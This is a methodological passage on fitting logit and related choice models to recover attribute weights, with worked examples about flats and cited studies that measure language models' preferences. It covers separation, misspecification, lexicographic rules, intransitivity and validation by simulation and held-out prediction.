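Fitting one regression to everybody's answers, as one might when each person has answered only a few questions, can give misleading weights. Suppose half of a group gives quiet a weight of 6 and the other half gives it no weight. Between two flats that differ only in noise, the first half chooses the quiet one 99.8 per cent of the time and the second half 50 per cent. The pooled share is about 75 per cent, which corresponds to a weight of 1.1. This weight describes neither half and is well below the average of 3. If half the group wanted a lively street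 as much as the others wanted quiet, the pooled weight would be zero.

A mixed logit model lets the weights vary between choosers according to a distribution $f$, often a normal distribution whose mean and spread the software estimates. The probability of all the answers from one chooser is an average over the possible weights:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid b)\, f(b)\, db$$

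The product sits inside the integral because one person's answers all come from the same weights. If some people always choose quiet flats and others ignore noise, that is evidence of different tastes, while the same total number of quiet choices spread evenly over everyone looks like random variation. The shape of $f$ is still an assumption, and a single bell curve fits the half-and-half group badly.

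Hierarchical logit models have the same structure but also estimate each person's weights, usually with Bayesian methods. They combine the person's own answers with the group's distribution, each counting in proportion to its precision. Suppose the group's weights on quiet average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person's 50 answers point to a weight of 0 with a standard error of 0.9. The combined estimate is about 1.5. This is a sensible guess for a typical member of the group, but it makes someone who doesn't care about noise appear to care almost as much as the average member. When a person's choices are separated, the group's distribution also gives a plausible size for their weights. This is better than using a prior picked for convenience, but it is still not evidence about that person.

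Reusens and colleagues decided against a mixed logit because they fitted each language model separately, with a fixed prompt, and so had no population of choosers. Their reasoning holds for a single set-up, but not for a study that pools several models or personas.

### Warning signs

Some problems are visible in the coefficient table or show up with one more fit:

- Very large coefficients, especially with large standard errors, suggest that the data are separated or close to it. Gemini's price coefficient in the hotel-room experiment was −13.25 per standard deviation. Between the cheapest and most expensive rooms, that implies odds of more than a quadrillion to one, which 240 choices cannot establish. With the options swapped, the coefficient was −10.67.
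- A coefficient on price with the wrong sign can mean that the chooser treats a high price as a sign of quality, that price is correlated with another attribute, or that the choices contain little information. Baig and colleagues decided in advance to convert effects into dollars only if hotels were chosen less often at each higher price.
- A large position term means that the order of the options decides many of the answers. Reusens and colleagues excluded four smaller models partly for this reason. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, always picked the first option, so its choices contained no information about the attributes.
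- Weights that move with the penalty show that the data do not determine them. A simple check is to refit with a penalty ten times weaker and one ten times stronger. If only the overall size changes, the ratios are still usable. If the ratios or signs change too, the study needs more questions or fewer attributes.

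## What the weights mean when the chooser does not use a weighted sum

A fitted regression can pass every check in the last section even if the chooser doesn't use a weighted sum. It will assign a large weight to rent for someone who always takes the cheaper flat, and a weight to size for someone who rules out small flats and then picks at random from the rest. The meaning of these weights depends on the chooser's rule and, to a surprising extent, on which flats the researcher showed.

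### A weighted sum with the wrong noise

The mildest departure from the logit model is a chooser who does add up the attributes but whose noise has some other distribution. Such a chooser might answer one question in five by tossing a coin. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, and Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, gave conditions under which the regression still recovers the direction of the weights, meaning their ratios but not their overall size. For choices between two flats, the conditions are roughly these:

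- The choice depends on the attributes only through one weighted sum, $v$. The noise can have almost any distribution, but it can't depend on rent or size separately.
- The log-likelihood is concave and reaches its maximum at finite weights.
- Among all questions with the same $v$, the average difference on each attribute is a straight-line function of $v$.

The third condition, linearity, is the hardest to satisfy. It holds for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution, whether or not the attributes are correlated. For example, if the differences are independent and normal with equal variances, and the weights are 4, 2 and 1, questions with a weighted sum of $v$ have average differences of $4v/21$ on rent, $2v/21$ on size and $v/21$ on quiet.

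Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a short proof. Take any candidate weights, and let $s$ be the weighted sum they give for a question. By the linearity condition, questions with the same $v$ have an average $s$ of $cv$ for some number $c$. What remains, $s - cv$, can't help to predict the answer $y$, because the answer depends only on $v$. It only makes the predicted probabilities vary for no reason, and because the log-likelihood $\ell$ is concave, this variation lowers its average:

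$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(s, y)] \leq \mathbb{E}[\ell(cv, y)]$$

The true weights multiplied by $c$ therefore fit at least as well as the candidate, whatever the candidate was.

This argument allows $c$ to be zero or negative, which would erase or reverse every estimated preference. Ruud did not rule this out. In *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, Chang, Park and Yan (2025) prove that $c$ is positive if the noise always has a median of zero, at least one attribute that matters varies continuously without limits, and no choice is certain.

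That last requirement excludes a chooser without noise, whose choices are separated and have no finite estimate. The researcher can still recover the direction by subtracting the rejected flat's levels from the chosen flat's and averaging the results over all questions. If the level differences between the two flats are independent and normal with variance 1, a noise-free chooser with weights of 4, 2 and 1 produces averages of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.17, which have the right ratios. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, prove that an estimator of this kind works even when the form of the noise is unknown and chance reverses nearly half of the answers. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty also finds the right direction for such data, given enough questions.

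### Questions that break the guarantee

Cramer (2005) notes in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* that Ruud conceded the linearity condition was "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Survey analysts have to use the attribute values in their data. A conjoint researcher chooses the levels and could draw rents and sizes from a normal distribution, since a question about a rent of 1,037 is no harder to ask than one about 1,000. But most designs use only a few levels, and some attributes, such as country of origin, have no numerical scale.

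Occasional random choices can distort the ratio between the estimated weights. Suppose the two flats in every question differ by the full range on both rent and size, and a chooser with weights of 4 on rent and 2 on size decides a fifth of the questions by tossing a coin. This chooser takes a flat that is better on both attributes 90 per cent of the time and a flat that is cheaper but smaller 80 per cent of the time. Logistic regression converts those shares into weights of 1.8 and 0.38, a ratio of 4.7 instead of 2. The estimated weight on size depends on the gap between the two shares, which the coin tosses narrow by capping every share at 90 per cent. If the differences were normally distributed, the same coin tosses would shrink both weights but leave their ratio at 2.

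Without noise, these questions reveal even less. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012) point out in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* that weights of 1 and 0.5 produce the same choices as weights of 1 and −0.5. With either set of weights, the chooser always takes the cheaper flat, so even infinitely many answers can't show whether the chooser likes or dislikes large flats. Ai and colleagues prove that this problem shrinks when many attributes matter and none dominates. A study with three attributes, one of which counts more than the others combined, is close to the worst case.

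Skewed attributes cause errors too. Park and Weisberg simulated data in which the true relation was a curve and fitted a straight line. When both attributes were skewed (exponentially distributed) and the true weights were 1 and −1, the estimated direction was wrong by 26 degrees on average. An error of that size can make one of two equally important attributes look almost three times as important as the other. With the same skewed attributes but weights of 1 and 1, the linearity condition holds, and the error was small. Whether a design is safe can therefore depend on the weights the researcher is trying to find.

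*Active sets of predictors for misspecified logistic regression* (Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, 2016) proves that for any form of noise there is some distribution of the attributes for which the fitted logit gives weight only to attributes that don't matter. That distribution was constructed deliberately, and ordinary designs should do much better. *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) derives conditions, which it describes as easy to satisfy, under which at least the signs of the weights are right. The ratios are less reliable. In one of Guggisberg's simulations, the true weights were −2 and 1 and the amount of noise varied between individuals. The estimates from an ordinary logit tended towards −0.86 and 0.63, so the ratio of their sizes was about 1.4 instead of 2.

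### Attributes that the regression leaves out

An omitted attribute that is independent of the others acts as noise, and Cramer gives a formula for the factor by which it shrinks their weights:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b_o^2\,\mathrm{var}(d_o)/(\pi^2/3)}}$$

where $b_o$ is the weight on the omitted attribute, $d_o$ is the difference between the flats on it, and $\pi^2/3$ is the variance of the difference between two standard Gumbel variables. Suppose the levels vary uniformly, so each difference has a variance of 1/6. Leaving quiet out of the flat regression shrinks the weights on rent and size by only 2 per cent. Leaving out rent shrinks the weights on size and quiet by 26 per cent, from 2 and 1 to about 1.5 and 0.74.

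Cramer tested the formula by simulating 100 data sets of 3,000 choices, in which the included attribute, the omitted one and the noise contributed equally. The formula predicts that the estimated weight will be about 0.70 of its true size. The estimates averaged 0.66 of the true size, or 0.61 when the omitted attribute had only two values. Both averages fell below the prediction because the combined noise no longer had the logistic distribution that the logit model assumes.

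The included attribute's average effect on the choice probability was 0.129 with or without the omitted attribute in the regression. Dropping a column from the regression does not change how the chooser behaves. Noise does, which is why it lowers AMCEs. Average effects and ratios are therefore better than raw coefficients for comparing studies that regress the same choices on different sets of attributes.

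Including an attribute that doesn't matter does less harm. According to *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models*, it leaves the other estimates consistent and only makes them somewhat less precise.

### A lexicographic chooser on two attributes

Now consider a lexicographic chooser, who compares sizes only when the rents are equal. Suppose first that every flat costs either 900 or 1,300 and measures either 40 or 80 square metres:

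| Flat A compared with flat B | Choice | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and larger | A | rent + size > 0 |
| Cheaper, same size | A | rent > 0 |
| Cheaper but smaller | A | rent > size |
| Same rent, larger | A | size > 0 |

Any positive weights predict every choice as long as the weight on rent is larger. The software will still estimate specific weights, about 5.0 for rent and 2.6 for space with a standard normal prior and 400 questions in the proportions expected from random draws. No amount of space would persuade this chooser to pay more rent, so the ratio of about two to one is not a rate at which they would trade one for the other. It comes entirely from the prior and the mix of questions.

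More levels of rent change the result. With five rents, the smallest difference is a quarter of the range, and the chooser will still take a flat that is cheaper by that much and smaller by the full range. The weight on rent must then be more than four times the weight on size:

| Rents shown | Smallest difference | Weights that fit every choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the full range | rent more than size |
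| 5 | 1/4 of the range | rent more than 4 times size |
| 41 | 1/40 of the range | rent more than 40 times size |
| Continuous, never equal | none | rent only, with a weight of zero on size |

In the last row the chooser never looks at size, so a weight of zero describes the choices correctly. The same person would still take the largest flat if all the rents were equal. Two researchers could therefore publish contradictory findings about this chooser only because they used different lists of rents. One might report that size counts half as much as rent, and the other that it doesn't count at all.

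### Ratings and prices in an online shop

Some language models appear to choose products lexicographically. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two products on a mock shopping site. The products' ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive product cost at most 50 per cent more. OpenAI's o4 Mini was 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had the higher rating. For 30 people who judged the same pairs, the increase was 5 percentage points.

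Cherep and colleagues then selected pairs with equal ratings. The effect of a lower price rose from 30 to 93 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and from 15 to 83 for OpenAI's o3, but fell from 33 to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4. They conclude that the models use hierarchical rules, choosing by price when the ratings are equal.

A weighted sum with little noise would produce much the same result. If a chooser always takes a product that is better on both price and rating, and takes the higher-rated product in two thirds of the pairs where the other product is cheaper, the effect of rating is 67 points and the effect of price is 33, rising to 100 when the ratings are equal. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 65, 30 and 93. Under a strict rule of rating first, price would have had an effect only in pairs with equal ratings, which the original selection allowed but did not require.

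A further test is harder to reconcile with a weighted sum. When Cherep and colleagues varied how far apart the products were, larger differences had little extra effect. Even doubling the price only modestly changed how often the models chose the cheaper product. These models seem to respond more to which product is cheaper than to how much cheaper it is. A weighted sum could still describe their choices if each difference were coded as 1 or −1, but dividing another attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient would no longer give a value in dollars.

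Instructions also worked more like a switch than a change in one weight. When the prompt said the user valued expert recommendations, the models followed them almost every time, and price and rating lost most of their influence.

### Cut-offs, interactions and diminishing returns

Several other rules leave recognisable traces in the data:

| Rule | Example | Effect on the recovered weights | Sign to look for |
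|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Rejects flats under 50 m², then takes the cheaper one | The weight on size depends on how many flats are too small | One large step between part-worths and almost none elsewhere |
| Interaction | Cares about quiet only in large flats | The weight on quiet is an average over the sizes shown | Separate fits for small and large flats give different weights |
| Diminishing returns | Values the step from 40 to 60 m² more than the step from 60 to 80 | The weight per square metre falls when the flats get larger | Part-worths rise by smaller and smaller steps |
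| Context effect | Likes a flat more when a slightly worse version of it is also on offer | The weights change with the list of options | Adding an option changes the odds between two others |

Under the cut-off rule, if sizes of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 square metres are equally common, 32 per cent of random pairs contain exactly one flat that is too small. Size decides those pairs, and rent decides nearly all the rest. If the smallest flat measures 50 square metres, size never affects the choice and its weight is zero.

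Separate part-worths can reproduce this rule perfectly, with a step between 40 and 50 square metres that is larger than the whole effect of rent, so a perfect fit doesn't show whether the chooser has a cut-off or just a very strong preference. GPT-4's near-total rejection of applicants who had once entered the country without authorisation could likewise be either. Offering more in return, such as a flat of 40 square metres for 300 a month, can test this. If the chooser takes the flat, a low enough rent can make up for its size, and the chooser has no strict cut-off.

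Two cut-offs together also create an interaction. Suppose the chooser rejects any flat that is too small or too noisy. Too much noise then changes the decision about a large flat but not about a small one, which the chooser would reject anyway. A regression without a product term would estimate a single effect of noise for both kinds of flat.

Coefficients are better than AMCEs for detecting interactions. In the flat example, the AMCE of quiet depended on whether rents varied, although the chooser's weighted sum had no interaction. Percentages can also suggest diminishing returns that mostly disappear on the logit scale. In the hotel audit, if the three prices were equally common, hotels won about 37, 16 and 7 per cent of their choice sets as the price rose in two steps of $60. The first step lowered the share by about 21 points and the second by about 9, but a share of 16 per cent can't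 fall by another 21 points. The log odds fell by about 1.2 for the first step and 0.9 for the second, so the two steps were much more alike on that scale.

A chooser may also care less about saving 100 when both flats are expensive. The difference between the squared rents can capture this, because

$$x_A^2 - x_B^2 = (x_A - x_B)(x_A + x_B)$$

lets the effect of the difference depend on the overall level of rent.

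### Options that affect each other

Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented three ways that a third option changes people's choices between two others. A new flat takes most of its share from the flats it resembles (the similarity effect). A flat is chosen more often when the list includes another flat that is worse on every attribute (the attraction effect). A flat is also chosen more often when it becomes the middle option between two extremes (the compromise effect). All three violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the logit model implies.

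*Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1984) develops tests of whether the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same when a third is removed. In the best-known version, the researcher fits the model to all the options, then removes one and refits the model to the decisions in which the chooser picked one of the others. If the property holds, the two sets of weights differ only by chance. With a language model, the researcher can instead ask the question again without the third option.

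Rajput and colleagues ran such a test on the hosted model Jev. The model labelled bank customers' messages and other short texts, so the results may not carry over to preferences. When they added a label that resembled the leading wrong answer, the new label took probability mainly from that wrong answer, and the log odds moved by 0.10 towards the correct answer. This is a similarity effect, since an attraction effect would have moved the log odds towards the wrong one.

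They also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The logit model predicts that the correct label's probability will drop from 0.66 to 0.49, because it treats the paraphrase as a separate option. Elimination by aspects is a rule in which the chooser repeatedly picks a desirable feature and discards the options that lack it. It predicts that the correct label will stay at 0.66 and the two versions of the wrong answer will split the rest equally. Neither rule fits the results, because the correct label stayed close to 0.66, at 0.64, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability shared by the two versions.

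The distortion grew with the length of the list, and the typical shift in the log odds was about 1 with 255 options. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removed almost all of the distortion, but the highest-scoring label was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Questions with only two options avoid the problem but can't show whether the weights would hold for a longer list.

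### More than one set of weights

A chooser can also switch between rules from one answer to the next. Suppose that someone picks an attribute at random each time and takes whichever flat is better on it:

| | Rent | Size | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flat B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Flat A beats flat B on rent and quiet, so this chooser takes A two thirds of the time. Flat B beats flat C on rent and size, and flat C beats flat A on size and quiet, so the chooser takes B over C and C over A at the same rate. These majority choices form a cycle. In a logit without a position term, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, so the best fit is 50 per cent for each pair. The chooser would look indifferent among the three flats despite using a clear criterion for every decision.

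In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for patterns like this in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

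Occasional circles can arise by chance, so Chawla and colleagues tested a stronger implication of a single ranking with independent noise: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The violations were too large for chance in nearly every combination of model and task. They persisted when the researchers held prompt wording and option order fixed, so changes in those did not explain them.

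The alternative they fitted has up to five rankings. For each answer the chooser draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then follows a Bradley–Terry model, except that with probability $\alpha_k$ it picks at random:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(u_{ik}-u_{jk})}}\right]$$

In most cases this model predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. One ranking was enough to describe some language models on a given task. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking for the moral dilemmas, which favored protecting children and pregnant women, but about three for the jokes.

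The evidence against a single ranking is much stronger than the evidence for any particular set of several. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", but the rankings may not be competing sets of values. On a factual task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confused knowledge of Denver. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could also produce some of the violations. The number of rankings is uncertain too, because in their simulations the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, and several of the estimates were above four.

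These models score whole items. To apply them to attributes, a researcher would give each component its own weights on rent, size and quiet. The result would be a mixed logit whose weights vary from answer to answer.

### Why the wrong weights can predict well

Dawes and Corrigan (1974), in *Linear Models in Decision Making*, explained why a linear model's predictive success is weak evidence about the chooser's rule. In the data sets they examined, random weights with the right signs predicted outcomes about as well on average as weights fitted to experts' judgements, and equal weights did better. They gave three reasons: more of each attribute tends to be better whatever the levels of the others, measurement error obscures curved relationships and interactions, and moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking of the options.

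If the attribute differences are independent and normal with equal variances, two noise-free choosers whose weights point in directions $\theta$ degrees apart agree on a share $1-\theta/180$ of their choices. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 are 28 degrees from equal weights, so a chooser with those weights agrees with an equal-weights chooser 84 per cent of the time. The first chooser also agrees 84 per cent of the time with someone who looks only at rent, but the equal-weights and rent-only choosers agree with each other on only 70 per cent of pairs. An accuracy of 84 per cent therefore does not rule out either the equal-weights or the rent-only description.

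This depends on how the attributes go together. Here is the agreement when the flats differ only in rent and size:

| Correlation between low rent and large size | Weights of 4 and 2 against equal weights | Rent only against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 83% |
| 0 | 90% | 75% |
| −0.8 | 75% | 60% |

Most sensible rules pick the same flat when cheap flats tend to be large, but they diverge when cheap flats tend to be small, because nearly every choice then requires a trade-off. *When Choice Models Fail* (Johnson, Meyer and Ghose, 1989) showed that weighted-sum models can approximate non-compensatory rules poorly when attributes are negatively correlated. Such correlations are common in real markets, where few landlords offer a large flat at the lowest rent. Weights that predict well in a randomised experiment may therefore do worse on real listings.

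Negatively correlated attributes help test the chooser's decision rule, but strong correlations make the estimates of individual weights less precise. One solution is to estimate the weights from questions with independently drawn attribute levels and test the rule on a separate block with negatively correlated attributes.

### Comparing rival rules

To compare a weighted sum with another rule, the researcher must derive predictions from both for the same questions. A lexicographic rule needs an error rate, because without one a single choice that broke the rule would refute it, and that rate should be the same for all questions. Suppose the chooser with weights of 4, 2 and 1 faces the first section's pair 20 times and takes the larger, quieter flat B in 12 of them. A rent-first rule can fit this with an error rate of 60 per cent, but it would then predict that the chooser usually rejects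 a flat that is cheaper, larger and quieter. With a more believable error rate of 10 per cent, the log-likelihood of the 20 answers is −28.5, compared with −13.5 for the weighted sum.

If two rules agree on 84 per cent of pairs, only about 16 in 100 randomly drawn questions can separate them. Before collecting any data, the researcher should therefore simulate both rules on a large pool of pairs and keep the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Pairs with a moderate difference on the most important attribute, such as flats A and B, work well to distinguish a lexicographic rule from a weighted sum.

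A rule with more parameters will nearly always fit the data better, so a fair comparison tests each rule on questions that were not used to fit it. Chawla and colleagues split the pairs into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the answers in the fifth. They kept all the answers to a pair in the same group so that a model could not do well on a swapped or reworded question just because the original was used to fit it.

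Even if one model clearly predicts best, it may not show which rule the chooser uses. McFadden and Train prove that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. A mixed logit that predicts best may therefore have found several real sets of weights, or it may be approximating another rule, such as a cut-off. Success is stronger evidence for a narrow rule, because a narrow rule could easily have failed. If a rent-first rule with a 5 per cent error rate predicts new choices as well as a flexible model, the rent-first rule is the better explanation. If no rule clearly predicts best on questions chosen to tell the rules apart, the weights still summarise the choices, but only for flats like those in the study.

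## Testing recovered weights on known rules, new choices and altered options

Researchers can test recovered weights in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. They can simulate choosers with known weights, refit the regression on separate parts of the data, predict choices left out of the regression, and alter the options to see whether the choices change as the weights imply. Simulation requires no real chooser, so researchers should do it before collecting data, while they can still change the questions.

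### Simulating choosers with known weights

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe a check called parameter recovery. For a study of flats, the steps are:

1. Take the exact list of questions that the real chooser will see, including swapped and repeated versions.
2. Draw a set of weights and a position preference for a simulated chooser.
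3. Calculate the probability of A for each question and draw an answer at random with that probability.
4. Run the whole analysis on these answers, including any penalty and any conversion into ratios or money.
5. Repeat for several hundred simulated choosers and plot the recovered weights against the true ones.

The plot can reveal a bias that the correlation hides. For example, a penalty that halved every weight would leave the correlation at 1. The correlation also depends on how widely the simulated weights vary. After 50 choices, the flat chooser's weight on quiet has a standard error of about 0.9. With an error of that size, the correlation between true and recovered weights is about 0.74 if the true weights have a standard deviation of 1 across choosers, and 0.96 if they have a standard deviation of 3. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating weights over the range found in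 fits to real data or in earlier studies. In their example, simulated players learned which of two slot machines paid better, and the parameter that acts like the scale could be recovered accurately only between about 1 and 10. Above that range, players with different values behave almost identically, much like choosers whose answers are separated.

They also suggest checking whether the recovered weights are correlated when the true ones are not. Such a correlation means that, with the questions used, a change in one weight can offset a change in another. A researcher could mistake the correlation for a fact about the choosers.

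Recovery can be poor even for the model that fits best. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) simulated 73 people who each made 60 choices between two ways of dividing money. A seven-parameter model had scored best on BIC, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, but its true and recovered parameters correlated at only 0.63.

Weights can be hard to recover when two quantities have nearly the same effect on choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated choosers with beliefs about how likely each outcome is, values for the outcomes, and a sensitivity that works like the scale. The fit recovered the sensitivity well but could hardly separate beliefs from values, since a chooser may avoid an option because a loss seems likely or because it seems terrible. Adding choices with stated probabilities solves this in theory, but with the same total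 number of choices it narrowed the intervals for the values by less than 1 per cent. The model still passed a standard calibration check, which tests whether intervals contain the true value as often as they should, but intervals can pass that check and still be too wide to be useful.

The researcher should also simulate choosers who don't use a weighted sum, to find out whether the analysis notices:

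| Simulated chooser | What a sound analysis should show |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | Intervals that include zero about 95 per cent of the time, and predictions of new choices no better than chance |
| Always takes the first flat | A position term with no finite estimate, and attribute weights that the data do not determine |
| Compares rents, then sizes if the rents are equal | A warning of separation, and weights that change with the penalty |
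| Rejects flats under 50 m², then takes the cheaper one | One large step in the part-worths for size |
| Picks an attribute at random each time | Large differences on an attribute have no more effect than small ones |

If the analysis returns neat weights for all five and shows no sign of a problem, then neat weights for the real chooser are weak evidence that it decides by a weighted sum.

Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario. It shows that the questions and software can find the weights of a chooser who follows the model, but not that the real chooser follows it. Chandak and colleagues recovered the weights of 500 simulated choosers facing their clinical dilemmas. Training a language model on choices made with target weights is a harder test, because the chooser is then a real network rather than the fitted formula.

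### Refitting on halves and repeated runs

A split-half test checks whether the weights depend on which questions happened to be in the study. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, the researchers split the source items at random, fitted their model to each half, correlated the two sets of estimates and averaged the results over 100 splits. Each half has only half the data, so they applied the Spearman–Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of the full set from the correlation $r$ between halves:

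$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.6 between halves becomes 0.75. All versions of a question should again stay in the same half. The weights from the two halves can also differ in scale. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) deals with a similar problem by giving both sets of estimates the same mean and standard deviation before measuring the errors. With attribute weights, comparing ratios is simpler.

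Ratios are also more informative than correlations when there are only a few attributes. Suppose half of the questions about flats give weights of 5 for rent, 1.5 for size and 1 for a third attribute, and the other half give 3, 2 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of weights is 0.92, but rent counts 3.3 times as much as size in the first half and only 1.5 times as much in the second.

Repeating the whole study is also useful if some repeats should give a different result. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, describes a plan to compare rankings across five runs and four wordings of the question. The fourth wording asked about a film's fit with an audience instead of its merits, and the researchers expected it to change the ranking. If the ranking stayed the same under every wording, it might reflect something other than the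 question, such as the fame of the titles.

Weights estimated from two halves of the data can agree closely and still be wrong. A heavy penalty in the regression pulls both sets towards the same values, and a lexicographic chooser produces nearly the same misleading weights in each half. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found split-half reliabilities of 0.927 to 0.995 for questionnaires in which language models describe themselves, but also a gap between these descriptions and the models' behaviour. Freedman and Toni found something similar when they had language models score how decisive each attribute was, then added up the scores for and against each option. The choices implied by these scores agreed across versions of the same problem 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for the models' direct choices.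 But the most common implied choice matched the prediction of a regression on the direct choices for only 73.8 per cent of problems, compared with 87.0 per cent for the most common direct choice.

### Predicting choices that the regression has not seen

Predicting held-out choices can show that the attributes matter and that the estimated weights are better than a cruder rule. Interpreting the accuracy requires a baseline and a ceiling. If the attribute differences are independent and normal with a variance of 1/6, and the chooser has weights of 4, 2 and 1 with standard logistic noise, then someone who knew those weights could predict about 77 per cent of the choices, and someone who assumed equal weights could predict about 73 per cent. An accuracy of 75 per cent would therefore be close to the best possible, even though it might look unimpressive compared with the 50 per cent expected from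 guessing.

Freedman and Toni built 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing in each of their three themes (drugs, policies and software). Every problem was a real trade-off in which each option was better on at least one of the four attributes. Each appeared in four versions, because the researchers varied the order of the attributes as well as the labels. The eight set-ups were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a thinking and a non-thinking setting. Freedman and Toni fitted a separate binomial logit for each theme and set-up and compared its predictions on the test problems with two rules that need no fitting:

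| | Logit | Equal weights | Option better on more attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 70.3% | 62.4% |
| Policies | 83.2% | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| Software | 80.0% | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| All | 80.4% | 69.2% | 63.4% |

The 11-point advantage over equal weights is good evidence that the models weighted the attributes unequally. Two answers to the same problem agreed only 73.3 per cent of the time, so a rule that gives one answer per problem could match at most about 86 per cent of the answers. Accuracy across set-ups ranged from 64.6 per cent (Ministral-3-14B on software) to 89.0 per cent (GPT-5-mini on policies), both in the thinking setting.

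Freedman and Toni also tried two more flexible models. One gave separate coefficients to differences of one level and two levels, and the other looked up the share of A answers for each combination of attribute differences. Both predicted about 80.5 per cent of the choices. The first result suggests that it was reasonable to assume equal steps between low, medium and high. The second is weaker evidence against interactions than it seems, because many of the 464 possible combinations that involve a trade-off had little or no training data, and for those the lookup model falls back on the additive estimates.

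People's choices can also be used to test whether a weighted sum predicts better than simpler rules. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) compared several rules for predicting how respondents choose between profiles of other people. In its general task, a rule that gave every matching attribute equal weight predicted about 67 per cent of choices, and a decision tree that took the attributes in order of their AMCEs predicted about 70 per cent. A model with unequal weights beat both in all three of the study's tasks. The decision tree is a useful baseline because it resembles a lexicographic rule. Beating these rules shows much more than beating chance would, because wrong weights often predict well.

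### Which attribute decided the choice?

Freedman and Toni also asked each model to name the single most important attribute for its choice. They compared the answer with what they call the driver, the attribute whose contribution $b_i d_i$ most favours the option the regression predicts. The answer matched the driver 61.0 per cent of the time.

Some mismatches occur because two attributes contribute similar amounts. In the first section's pair of flats, the larger size adds 1.5 points in favour of flat B and the quiet courtyard adds 1. With 400 choices, estimation error alone could reverse that order in roughly one study in eleven. A chooser who named quiet would also be nearly right, but the comparison would count the answer as wrong. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by the gap between the two largest contributions to the chosen side. In the quarter with the smallest gaps, the named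 attribute differed from the one with the largest contribution 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent in the quarter with the largest gaps. Part of this fall may occur because the gap tends to be large when only one attribute favours the chosen option, which leaves the chooser only one sensible attribute to name.

That limited choice of answers also makes the 61.0 per cent less impressive. If the three levels are equally common, naming any attribute on which the chosen option is better would match the driver roughly half the time, compared with a quarter for a random guess among all four attributes. The models didn't name attributes blindly, since they rarely picked an irrelevant one. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the new attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, and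 it was the driver in 1.1 to 1.6 per cent. The match rate is still only modest evidence that a model can tell which of several relevant attributes mattered most.

In a further test, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, with each plan described by six attributes. The logit predicted 84.7 per cent of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. Freedman and Toni defined the driver here by the model's actual choice instead of the predicted one. The named attribute matched the driver 64.4 per cent of the time for GPT-5-mini and 56.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

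### Changing or removing an attribute

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model captures how choices respond to change. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated players of slot-machine games whose rules for choosing were known. In one version, the players relied on past rewards apart from some random choices. A fine-tuned Llama model predicted new choices better than a simple learning formula did, with an average log loss of 0.39 against 0.56 (lower is better). Xie then replaced the past rewards in the input with another player's. This raised the true rule's loss by 2.07 but Llama's by only 0.19. The simple formula's probabilities changed more like the true rule's than Llama's did. In a second game, Llama predicted choices better than the formula, and its probabilities also changed more like the true rule's.

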